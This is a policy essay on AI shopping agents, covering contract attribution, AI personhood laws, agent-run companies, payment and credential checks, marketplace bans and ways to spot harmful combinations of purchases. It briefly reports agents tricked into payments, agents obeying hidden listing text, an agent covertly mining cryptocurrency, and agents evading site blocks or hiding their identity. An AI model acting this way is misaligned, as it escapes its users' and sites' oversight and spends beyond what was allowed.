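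The legal scholar Lauren Henry Scholz, as reported by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, argues that vague instructions to an agent do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. On this view, a principal who said "get whatever the workshop needs" could deny having agreed to buy a ten-ton press. Section 14 weakens the argument because it does not require anyone to review the terms. The argument would also disadvantage sellers, who never see the instructions. Standard terms could settle some of these disputes in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set for businesses, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May 2026.

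None of these rules helps a seller who doesn't know whose agent is bidding. UNCITRAL's guide says that article 7 attributes an action to a person rather than to the software, but that it doesn't establish who sent a message or who is liable.

### Laws against AI personhood

Four states have laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's governor signed the fourth in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient".

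These laws change little for a seller, because no US state treated AI systems as persons before they passed. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood in the future. It also points out that the four laws do not address whether a non-person may run a company. A company is a legal person and can own goods such as lathes.

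Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further and would bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office. A Kentucky proposal deals more directly with the people involved and would prevent anyone from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

### Companies between the purchase and the person

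When a limited liability company (LLC) buys a machine, the company owes the money, and its owners ordinarily risk only what they invested. Most owners have good reasons for this arrangement, but the seller may see only the company's name.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could in effect control an LLC with no members. US law lets an LLC's operating agreement set most of its internal rules, so the agreement could commit the company to whatever a program decides. If the only member then left, the program would direct a company with no human owner, even though no law recognized the program as a person. A widely used model statute sets a 90-day limit on LLCs without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the agreement can change.

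Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern's argument strains the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Delaware's LLC law, for example, generally dissolves a company that has no members unless a new member joins. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepts Bayern's argument and finds it alarming. LoPucki argues that states compete for company registrations, so a company could leave any state that tightened its rules, and that US governments often can't tell who controls the companies they register.

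Scherer's reply seems right about a company with no members, but it doesn't address the easier case of a human owner who keeps the company and lets an agent run it. Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an agent probably could not start an LLC by itself today because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. An owner can provide those when starting the company and then stop paying attention to it.

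Delaware may go further. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let AI agents run a new type of company in a supervised trial. Each would have a single member, which would have to be an organization, because the bill's definition excludes individuals. The company behind the agent would therefore have another company behind it. But the applicant would also have to:

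- name an individual as its contact
- disclose the criminal convictions of key staff
- prove that both companies have adequate capital
- open its records to audit
- be able to shut down the agent.

The state would know a good deal more about these companies than a seller would. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the bill would exempt many of the records from public disclosure. According to *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* (The Innovation Attorney), a contract would bind the company only if its compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. An auctioneer can't inspect that system before accepting a bid.

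Patibanda-Sanchez and the head of Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework, argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal entity would give responsibility and damages "a defined target". That is true of damages if the entity has enough money, but payment does not bring back missing equipment. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, warn that companies run only by machines would be a step towards disempowering people. In October, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware for documents about the bill, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The bill had not been introduced by November 19, 2026.

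Other legislators and researchers are trying related designs. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7843* (2026) would recognize companies governed by smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and limit each member's liability to their contribution unless someone proved fraud or willful misconduct. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) reports a pilot in development that uses limited companies in the European Union.

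### Who owns the company

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 so investigators could find out who was behind a company. From January 2024, an estimated 32 million companies had to start naming their owners to the Treasury's financial crimes office. On March 21, 2025, the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Companies formed abroad still had to report if they registered to do business in a US state, but no longer had to name American owners.

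In December 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the act as constitutional, which left the Treasury free to restore the requirement without new legislation. New York's reporting law took effect in January 2026 but covers only LLCs formed outside the United States. Britain, by contrast, has a public register of company owners, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities.

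The US exemption made little direct difference to auctioneers, who never had access to the federal register. It matters more to investigators tracing a suspicious purchase, who now have to get the owner's name from a bank or the company itself.

### What a payment reveals

Most ways of paying involve an identity check, but the seller rarely sees the results.

| Payment | Who checks the payer | What the seller usually learns |
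|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The payer's bank | The name on the account |
| Card | The bank that issued the card | Whether the bank approved the payment and, in some cases, whether the address matches |
| Cryptocurrency from an exchange account | The exchange, where the law requires it | The sending address |
| Cryptocurrency from a wallet the payer controls | Possibly nobody | The sending address |

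US banks collect an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For most company accounts, they must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more and one person who controls the company. A bank may therefore know who owns an LLC even though no government register lists them. An auctioneer who receives a transfer from the LLC sees only its name, but an investigator with a subpoena can get the bank's records. The bank's identity check does not show whether an AI agent sent the payment.

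Cryptocurrency is harder to trace to a person. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, identify three risks:

- **Autonomy.** No bank stands in the middle, so it may be impossible to stop or reverse a payment.
- **Anonymity.** The public ledger shows addresses instead of names, and an observer may not be able to tell an agent's payments from a person's.
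- **Automaticity.** A smart contract can pay a supplier as soon as it detects that set conditions have been met, so the supplier has less reason to find out who the buyer is.

Agents also make errors. One sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, and an attacker tricked another into sending about $100,000. Marino and Juels also cite Alibaba researchers who found that an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. This is closer to unprompted resource seeking than the unwanted purchases described earlier were, though the agent was not buying anything.

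Marino and Juels acknowledge that cryptocurrency is not completely anonymous or final, since exchanges can identify their customers, the issuers of some dollar-linked coins can freeze funds, and investigators can follow payments on the public ledger. They suggest spending limits and wallets that need a human signature, and want researchers to study how an agent might persuade people to approve payments without thinking. These safeguards would matter most for Qu and colleagues' self-sovereign agents, which would hold their own money.

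### What an agent credential proves

An agent credential gives a seller or bank evidence about the software placing an order. Many credentials use a digital signature, which the signer makes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since it was signed.

Card networks and AI companies announced several designs in 2025:

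| Design | Who signs or issues it | What it proves | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's operator signs | A registered agent sent this request to this site | Set separately |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Mastercard issues a payment token | A registered agent may use this cardholder's account | Set by the cardholder |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The user signs, and the seller signs the cart | The user approved the cart, or a purchase on stated terms | Written into the user's instruction |
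| OpenAI and Stripe's shared payment token | Stripe issues it | The buyer allowed a payment to this seller | A maximum amount and an expiry date |

Under AP2, a signature can cover an automated purchase. If the user is present, the seller signs a list of the goods and prices, and the user signs to approve it. If the user will be away, the user signs an instruction in advance, such as "a used lathe for under $6,000 by Friday", and the agent can then buy without asking again. In a dispute, the bank can compare the purchase with the signed instruction.

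The signature does not show what the lathe is for, so it would be the same for a repair shop as for a buyer planning to send the lathe to a country under sanctions. It also does not prove that the user read the terms or that the account holder was buying for themselves. An agent that follows hidden text in a listing can still make a valid purchase if the price is within the limit. Twenty instructions with a limit of $6,000 each allow $120,000 of spending unless someone checks the total.

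By 2026, these systems had reached ordinary shopping. In January, Google announced a wider shopping standard that works with AP2. It had developed the standard with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, none of which is an equipment auctioneer. ChatGPT Wallet followed in November. These launches show where shoppers could use credentials, but not how many purchases carried one.

### A named person for controlled goods

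One way to fill these gaps would be to require an identified adult to accept civil liability for every automated purchase of controlled goods. That liability would cover every statement the agent made to get the goods, and would apply even if the agent did something unexpected. The seller would not release the goods until the liable person had confirmed the order.

This would make someone answerable for purchases that no principal wanted. It would also give investigators someone to call about a false statement like the Philadelphia homicide tip. Someone who is personally liable also has a good reason to set a spending limit.

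Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to control AI systems, and want the systems registered so that they can't shield people from liability. Qu and colleagues would keep some liability for those who enable or profit from an agent, because giving the agent full legal personhood could shield them. AI Frontiers presents the opposing argument that an advanced agent with its own assets might respond to legal penalties, and that it may be hard to prove any human was at fault. It still concludes that today's language models probably should not have legal personhood. A rule that names a responsible person before the sale also reduces the need to prove fault afterwards.

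A list of everyone who buys sensitive equipment would be useful to thieves and competitors, and could embarrass people doing lawful research. A bank or government agency could reduce this risk by verifying the responsible person's identity, giving the seller only a reference number, and releasing the name under a court order. Privacy would be a much stronger objection if the rule also covered ordinary tools.

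If each check cost $20, it would add 1.3% to a $1,500 sale but 34% to the $58 batch lot that GAO's investigator bought. Buyers of controlled military surplus already complete an end-use certificate, so they would have little extra to do, but the rule would be a new burden for private distributors.

In practice, a company could choose a junior employee to take the blame, or someone could rent out their name. A person who confirms a thousand orders a day isn't really checking any of them. Sponsors would need to have authority over the agent, and the rule would need to limit how much each person could sponsor. With a limit of $50,000 per person, an organization would need 20 sponsors to buy $1 million of controlled goods.

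With those limits, the requirement seems worth its cost for controlled goods.

### Applying the scaling test

| Question | Payment checks | Agent credentials | Named liable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer's cost rise with the number of attempts? | Hardly, once the account is open | Hardly, unless someone adds up the limits | Yes, if each person has a limit |
| Does it rely on the buyer's statements? | Partly: banks verify identity but not the purpose of each purchase | Yes, for the purpose of the purchase | Yes, but someone is liable if they are false |
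| Can one mistaken approval be reused? | Yes, until the bank closes the account | Yes, within the credential's limits | Yes, up to the person's limit |
| Can a mistaken sale be undone? | The bank can sometimes reverse the payment | Only through the payment system | Only if someone recovers the goods |

Reversing a payment can leave the seller with neither the money nor the machine. Sellers of controlled goods therefore have a commercial reason to wait for the named person's confirmation before releasing them.

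## Marketplace limits on automated buying

Marketplaces can also limit what software does on their sites before payment. These limits were written mostly to protect the marketplaces' own business and their ordinary customers, but they also affect how easily an agent can bid on an item such as a lathe.

### Five tools

| Tool | What it catches | Whom it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Agents whose makers or users obey the rules | Honest users whose agents would do no harm |
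| Detection of automated traffic | Software that browses unlike a person | People with unusual habits or equipment, such as fast-working dealers and users of screen readers |
| Limits per account | One account that buys or reserves too much | Large buyers with a good reason, such as a school district |
| Human approval at checkout | Purchases that the user doesn't want | Buyers who can't respond in time |
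| Approved channels for agents | Agents with no registered operator | Small developers without an agreement |

When agents are rare, an agent detector can block more people than agents. Suppose agents make 100 of 10,000 visits, and the detector blocks 90% of agents and 1% of people. It would block 90 agents and 99 people. If agents made 1,000 of the visits, it would block 900 agents and 90 people.

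Cheq, a company that sells checks on shopping agents, recorded a 100-fold rise in agent traffic over 45 days, though agents still made up a small share of total traffic (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*).

A marketplace can also correctly detect automated activity but mistake it for a break-in. In October 2026, the software engineer Alex Wennerberg was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct when it posted more than 20 listings on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay concluded that someone had broken in, so it removed the listings and locked the account, as Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) describes.

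### eBay's ban

eBay's user agreement prohibited robots and scrapers long before shopping agents existed. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* sets the old clause beside its replacement, which took effect in February 2026. The old clause already covered any "automated means" of using the site for any purpose without eBay's permission. The new one adds examples: buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review.

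Read literally, the clause covers much more than automated buying, because an agent that only reads listings is also an automated means of using the site. In practice, eBay is more lenient. It told journalists that it allows AI search and some kinds of agent-assisted navigation.

eBay had put similar wording into its robots.txt file in December 2025, according to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025). Websites use such a file to give instructions to automated visitors, but it does not physically stop a visitor that ignores it. The instructions for eBay's shopping cart pages turn away every automated agent except Google's shopping bot, CX Network reports.

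eBay says the rules keep activity on the site predictable and let it apply safeguards and usage limits. It also has a commercial interest in deciding which AI its customers use. Fortune (2026) notes that it banned autonomous shopping agents while encouraging sellers to write listings with its own AI tool. An analyst quoted by E-Commerce Times thought that few purchases were fully automated when the ban came in, and that eBay's larger aim was to have agents that it could authenticate and measure.

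In November 2026, eBay's limits began to affect Muse, Meta's assistant. A user who had been getting a daily digest of watches found that Muse could no longer retrieve links or details, and Muse reported that the site had blocked it. Apetrei reports that journalists at The Verge then tried other searches and got inconsistent results. In some cases, Muse sent them to outside websites that copied eBay's listings. On November 12, access still seemed intermittent.

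eBay said that this was not a blanket ban and that it blocks unauthorized scraping when it detects it. It did not explain why Muse had lost access, and Meta declined to comment. The inconsistency could reflect imperfect detection or a deliberate distinction between kinds of request, and outsiders can't tell which. The copied listings are a problem either way. An agent that relies on them may see an old price or a fake item, and eBay can't see what the agent is looking for.

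### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, has tested whether a marketplace can enforce a ban in court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon says it told Perplexity that agents must identify themselves and that Comet was not allowed in its store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon added a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

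Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court granted an injunction against it because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction about a week later (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)) and canceled it on August 4.

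The August decision depends on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for what to do on the page.
4. The user's browser carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

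The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The law applies to access by a person, and the assistant is not a person. The judges also relied on the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. Under Amazon's interpretation, ordinary customers might have been committing a crime by using a shopping assistant.

This reasoning may not protect every agent. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the same court held that a website can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). The judges distinguished Comet from Power Ventures's service because Comet runs on the user's machine. Each of OpenAI's Dots has a cloud computer, and an agent that visits a shop from its maker's servers looks more like Power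 Ventures, which lost its case. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid connecting to sites directly from their own servers.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and must be able to set the terms of agents' access (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10 and left the August decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

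According to a footnote in the August decision, the outcome does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. In an amended complaint filed on September 21, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

Relying on user terms could shift the risk to customers, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If sites set up more contractual barriers, people could face serious legal risk if they don't check whether each site allows their assistant. But Goldman also sees a case for the law to back Amazon's wishes, which the company had made clear. For an auctioneer, closing the account is probably more useful than suing the customer.

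Amazon was also already using technical measures. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and ignores the personalized parts of Amazon's pages. The first two are security concerns, but the third is mainly about Amazon's business. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment details. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

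### Marketplaces that admit agents

Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, welcomed Muse in the same month that Amazon banned it (Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). It has also opened a catalog of a billion listings to agents that buy for their users. Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others.

Their business models probably explain much of the difference. Shopify makes money when its merchants sell more, wherever the customers come from. Amazon also sells advertising to reach shoppers who browse its pages, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable drill is unlikely to be influenced by those ads. A marketplace's openness to agents is therefore weak evidence of how safe it considers them.

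A shop that opens its site to agents can still limit what they do. It can let them search freely but require a signed credential before they pay, or cap how many items they can reserve. The RealReal, the resale site where Muse kept renewing its holds, has since updated its bot controls.

### What surplus auctions allow

Surplus auctions already automate part of the bidding. On GSA Auctions, GovPlanet (the military's contractor site) and Liquidity Services' GovDeals, a bidder can set a maximum price, and the site raises the bid as needed up to that amount. A person using this feature still chooses the lot and the maximum, but the site would receive the same bid if an agent chose them.

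GSA also publishes its auction listings through a public data feed. An agent can read the listings there without posing as a person or copying pages without permission, but it can't place bids through the feed.

All three sites require bidders to register, which identifies the account holder but not the agent. GovPlanet marks the items that need an end-use certificate. On GovDeals, the public body selling a lot can add its own conditions, so an agent has to read them for each lot.

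Commercial auction sites commonly prohibit robots and scrapers in language as broad as eBay's old clause. An auctioneer could use such a clause against an agent that bids, but most of these clauses date from when the concern was competitors copying listings. The federal rule on military surplus sales doesn't exclude software. An auctioneer that wants to allow some agents, or none, should say so directly, because otherwise a careful principal may not know whether its agent is breaking the rules.

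### The law against ticket bots

US law already limits automated purchases of event tickets. Ticket brokers have used software for years to buy seats faster than fans can. New York's attorney general reported in 2016 that one broker had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert within a minute, although the seller advertised a limit of four.

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, in December 2016. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and it forbids two things:

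- getting around a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase
- selling tickets obtained in this way, if the seller took part in the violation, could control it, or knew or should have known about it.

Despite its name, the act does not ban bots. An agent can legally buy two tickets if it respects the seller's controls, but a person who defeats those controls by hand may be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce the act, but ticket buyers can't sue under it.

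The FTC brought its first cases under the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in January 2021, more than four years after the act passed. It accused three New York brokers of using ticket bots, hidden internet addresses and hundreds of accounts in false names. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in civil penalties, but the brokers paid about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

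The FTC brought two more cases in 2025, for a total of five by the end of that year. In August it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, over at least 379,776 tickets bought in about a year for nearly $57 million. The FTC alleges that the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so checking each account separately would have found nothing wrong. The company denies using bots and says the act does not apply to it.

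In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. They allege that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits because it earned fees on both the first sale and the resale. One of Ticketmaster's internal reviews reportedly found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts. Live Nation disputes the claims. If the claims are true, Ticketmaster could link the accounts but had a financial reason not to act, as the military's sales contractor did before its contract changed in 2006.

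Nobody has a good measure of the act's effect. Bots were still common six years after it passed. Live Nation's president told the Senate in January 2023 that Ticketmaster had faced three times its previous record of bot traffic during a Taylor Swift presale, though there might have been even more without the law. Five cases in nine years are a weak deterrent to anyone who doubts they will be caught, and suspending the penalties weakens it further.

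Ticket sales differ from used equipment sales in several ways. Popular tickets often sell at a fixed price below what people would pay, so the fastest buyers can resell them at a profit. An auction sells to the highest bidder, and many equipment auctions stay open longer if someone bids near the end, which removes most of the advantage of speed. Someone also has to collect equipment such as a lathe, while tickets arrive by email.

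The harms also differ, because a ticket bot does damage by buying many seats, while a single sensitive component could do harm if it reached the wrong buyer. The biggest legal difference is that the BOTS Act protects limits that sellers have already posted. Most equipment auctions don't limit how many machines one buyer can take, so an equipment version of the act would have almost nothing to protect until sellers or regulators set quantity limits.

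### Do bans make agents hide?

Critics of bans argue that they keep out only the agents that obey them and give the rest a reason to pose as people. Suppose 1,000 agents visit an auction site, and 10 of them work for buyers with something to hide. If a ban turns away 600 of the other 990 and the remaining 390 continue undeclared, the site has 400 hidden agents to examine, including the 10 that are a problem. If the site had instead admitted declared agents and all 990 had declared themselves, it would have only the 10 to examine.

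These numbers are invented, and the result depends on honest agents having a reason to declare themselves, such as faster searches or a lower risk of being locked out. Dishonest principals can register agents too.

Some evidence suggests that bans cause agents to hide. Comet was allegedly updated within a day of Amazon's barrier, and Muse used copied listings when it couldn't reach eBay's. But Amazon says Muse did not identify itself even before the block. Developers may not identify their agents simply because nothing requires them to. If so, lifting bans would not be enough to make agents visible.

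Supporters of bans are right that they slow buyers down. A person who must search by hand and approve each order will assemble a workshop more slowly than software that watches every auction in the country. Even a ban that some buyers evade deters careful companies and gives the site a clear reason to close an account. A site that opened its checkout to any agent would lose that delay and might get nothing in return. This protection matters most for small auctioneers, which can't afford elaborate detection.

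Admitting declared agents and blocking undeclared ones seems better than banning all agents, at least for ordinary equipment. Limits should apply to each principal across all its accounts, because the Taylor Swift purchases show that per-account limits achieve little. The case for restriction is much stronger for controlled goods. Sites should accept automated orders for these only through an approved channel, with a named person confirming each one. Small sellers could rely on the credentials that card networks already issue instead of building their own systems.

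### Applying the scaling test

| Tool | Does the buyer's cost rise with the number of attempts? | Does it rely on the buyer's statements? | Can one mistaken approval be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Hardly, unless the site closes accounts | Yes, on whether software is bidding | Yes, until the site closes the account |
| Detection | Somewhat, since repeated visits leave more evidence | No | Yes, until the detector improves |
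| Limits per account | Only if new accounts are hard to open | Partly, on who owns the account | Yes, up to the limit |
| Human approval | Yes, in the person's time | Yes, on whether a person really looked | No, if every order needs a new approval |
| Approved channels | Yes, if limits follow the principal | Partly, since the site can verify the operator but not the purpose | Yes, until the site withdraws access |

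A site can sometimes cancel an order before the buyer collects the goods, but none of these tools recovers a machine after collection. They also treat every purchase alike, so an agent could stay within every limit and still buy a set of individually ordinary machines that would worry an expert who saw the whole list.

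## Spotting harmful combinations of ordinary goods

Most of the checks described so far apply to one item or one order at a time. A DEMIL code is assigned to a type of item, and an end-use certificate covers one sale. Neither records what else the buyer owns, so a buyer can pass every check and still end up with a dangerous collection.

To take a harmless example, someone secretly setting up an unlicensed bakery might buy an oven from a liquidator, a dough mixer from a school district and a display case from a café that is closing. All three sales are legal, and only somebody who saw all three would think of a bakery. The buyer's bank sees the payments and the sellers' names, but usually not what was in the lots.

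Software makes this kind of collecting easier because it can watch many sites at once. An agent might also spread its purchases over ten sellers just to save money, without trying to hide anything.

### GAO's laboratory purchases in 2003

Keeping all the records in one place helps only if someone compares them. GAO tested whether the military's surplus sales could help someone equip a biological weapons laboratory. It set up a fictitious company that bought used laboratory equipment and protective clothing between December 2002 and September 2003, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Home Grown Proliferation* (2003).

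Associated Press' *Terrorists able to buy lab equipment from U.S., panel warns* (2003) reports that the company paid $4,100 for goods that had originally cost $46,960, or about 9 cents on the dollar. CBS News' *Pentagon Sales A WMD Risk?* describes the equipment as in operating condition, but Government Executive's *House panel hot over online access to federal lab equipment* (2003) reports that the purchases included 379 defective protective suits.

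The company submitted an end-use certificate, and the military approved it because it saw no sign of questionable activity or an export violation. All the goods came from the military's own sales website, so its records could have revealed the combination, but the military checked for a suspicious buyer and didn't consider whether the goods were suspicious as a set.

In its November 2003 report, GAO called end-use certificates and export licenses "ineffective preventive controls". Certificates rely on buyers' statements. Export licenses matter only when goods leave the country, but GAO was worried about an attack inside the United States.

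GAO also found that other buyers had resold such equipment to customers in Canada, the Philippines, Malaysia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, in some cases to be shipped on to India and Pakistan. A US customs program monitored sales and exports of the types of equipment GAO bought, but it was legal to sell this equipment to the public. Over three and a half years, the military had sold at least 803 pieces of the four main kinds of equipment, and 286,000 protective suits.

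The military suspended the sales on September 19, 2003, before GAO's findings came out at a congressional hearing in October. It later carried out the risk assessment GAO had recommended, set controls on surplus laboratory equipment and stopped selling protective suits to the public. GAO closed that recommendation as implemented, but its public summary doesn't describe the controls on laboratory equipment, so an outsider can't tell whether they cover combinations or only single items.

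The military banned sales of the suits in January 2003, but GAO found that about 4,000 suits and 26,000 other pieces of protective gear were sold after that date. Among other things, GAO recommended coding such clothing more carefully, especially items that units had bought locally and that had only local stock numbers.

Some people thought GAO had picked the wrong target. Tom Shachtman, quoted in *Pentagon Sold Bio-Lab Gear Online*, argued that ordinary commercial outlets sold the same equipment, possibly the same outlets that had supplied the military. GAO acknowledged in its report that some of it was available elsewhere. Shachtman agreed that the military barely checked its buyers, and thought this would be easy to fix.

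The objection seems right about the equipment. A group that could afford $47,000 would lose little if the military stopped selling, because the discount matters mainly to buyers with small budgets. But the objection also weakens the case for leaving each seller to monitor its own sales, since only a check across several sellers can find the collection.

### The EU's rules on explosives precursors

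The European Union has a system for part of this problem, though it deals with chemicals rather than machines. It covers explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses, many of them in household products, that people can also use to make explosives. *Meldplicht* (2023), a Dutch leaflet for shops, explains that the products are often harmless by themselves but can do great damage in certain combinations.

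The current regulation, from 2019, has two tiers. Members of the public may not buy restricted substances above set strengths unless their country issues licenses. They can buy substances in the other tier freely, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) covers 28 countries, of which 17 have a ban and at least eight license one or more substances. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, licensing authorities must consider whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a weaker or different product would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record.

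The regulation lists an unusual combination of substances among the warning signs of a suspicious purchase. Sellers and online marketplaces may refuse a suspicious purchase, and they must report it within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. Sellers must also report attempted purchases, so refused sales are recorded too. Each country runs at least one contact point that takes reports day and night.

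The European Commission's *Online marketplaces* (2019) explains that the original proposal exempted marketplaces that act as intermediaries from having procedures to detect suspicious purchases. Had this exemption survived, it would have helped automated buyers avoid detection, because a marketplace can see orders spread across many small sellers, which no single seller can.

There is some evidence that reporting works. In 2015, a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop a planned attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt, according to a 2018 European Commission impact assessment. The assessment, which covers the EU's earlier rules from 2013, also found that fewer precursors were on the market and that police cases involving them had fallen significantly in some countries.

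It also found serious weaknesses:

- The number of reports varied widely between countries.
- Some buyers falsely claimed to need a substance for their work.
- Some countries relied on a register of buyers, but people planning suicide attacks were willing to give their names, and police often saw the register too late.
- Some buyers made several purchases, at different times and by different methods, which made them harder to trace and report.
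- Online marketplaces had weaker controls than shops. In a public consultation, 77% of respondents were concerned about internet sales, mainly because sellers find it hard to identify the buyer.

The 2019 regulation most directly addressed the weakness in online sales. Purchases spread over time are still a problem because the duty to report begins when an individual seller becomes suspicious. Reports may also go to different offices. Germany's contact points are 16 separate state police offices, which can see a pattern across state lines only if they share the reports they receive.

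Automated buying makes it even harder for sellers to spot a suspicious buyer. A shopkeeper can notice a customer who seems nervous or can't explain what a product is for, but an agent ordering online shows no nervousness and can write a fluent explanation.

The European Commission confirmed in February 2026 that it was reviewing the regulation. Its earlier consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, asked about "alternative" precursors, which points to a limit of any fixed list, since buyers can switch to something that isn't on it. In November 2026, two European Parliament committees backed draft rules that would extend similar duties to chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Marketplaces would have to verify sellers' authorizations before a listing goes live (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) gives the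 vote as 85 to four). Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reports that the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, has also issued guidelines on checking customers, partly because online trade has grown.

### What sellers would have to share

A version for used equipment would first need a buyer identifier that is the same at every seller. Dutch shops already have one for licensed chemicals. A rule in the Staatscourant (2021), the government gazette, requires them to record the license number, the buyer's identity document, the product and the quantity for each sale, and to keep the record for 18 months. Two shops that sell to the same license holder therefore record the same license number. Used lathes have no such license, but the reference number suggested earlier for a named liable person could serve as the identifier.

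Sellers would also need to know when to send a report. Dutch financial institutions use both fixed rules, such as a cash limit, and their own judgment. An auctioneer can't judge a combination it doesn't see, so sellers would have to rely mostly on fixed rules. For example, they could report every sale above a certain value in a few categories of equipment.

The list of worrying combinations should probably stay with the body that receives the reports. If the government published it, people planning harm could use it to choose what to buy. Sellers need to know only the categories. The Commission similarly withheld details of past incidents from its 2018 assessment because they could have exposed weak points.

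The receiving body would do the comparing. The Commission's overview of the precursor rules gives no EU-wide count of reports, but banking shows what such a body can handle. FIU-Nederland's *FIU Nederland Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) covers the Dutch office that receives reports of unusual payments:

| Dutch reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Institutions that reported at least once | 1,779 |
| Unusual transactions reported | 3,055,362 |
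| Transactions that the office declared suspicious | 92,043 |
| Files containing suspicious transactions | 15,068 |

Institutions filed about 40% of the reports on their own judgment. The number of transactions the office declared suspicious equaled 3% of those reported that year, although some may have come from earlier reports. Files held about six suspicious transactions on average, so the office was often looking at a series of payments rather than one.

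An AI company might spot a harmful combination earlier than any seller. If one agent does all the buying, the company that runs it can see the whole shopping list before the agent pays. Regulators could give such companies a duty to report, like the one EU marketplaces have, covering a short list of equipment. This would miss people who run an agent on their own computers or divide the work among agents from several companies.

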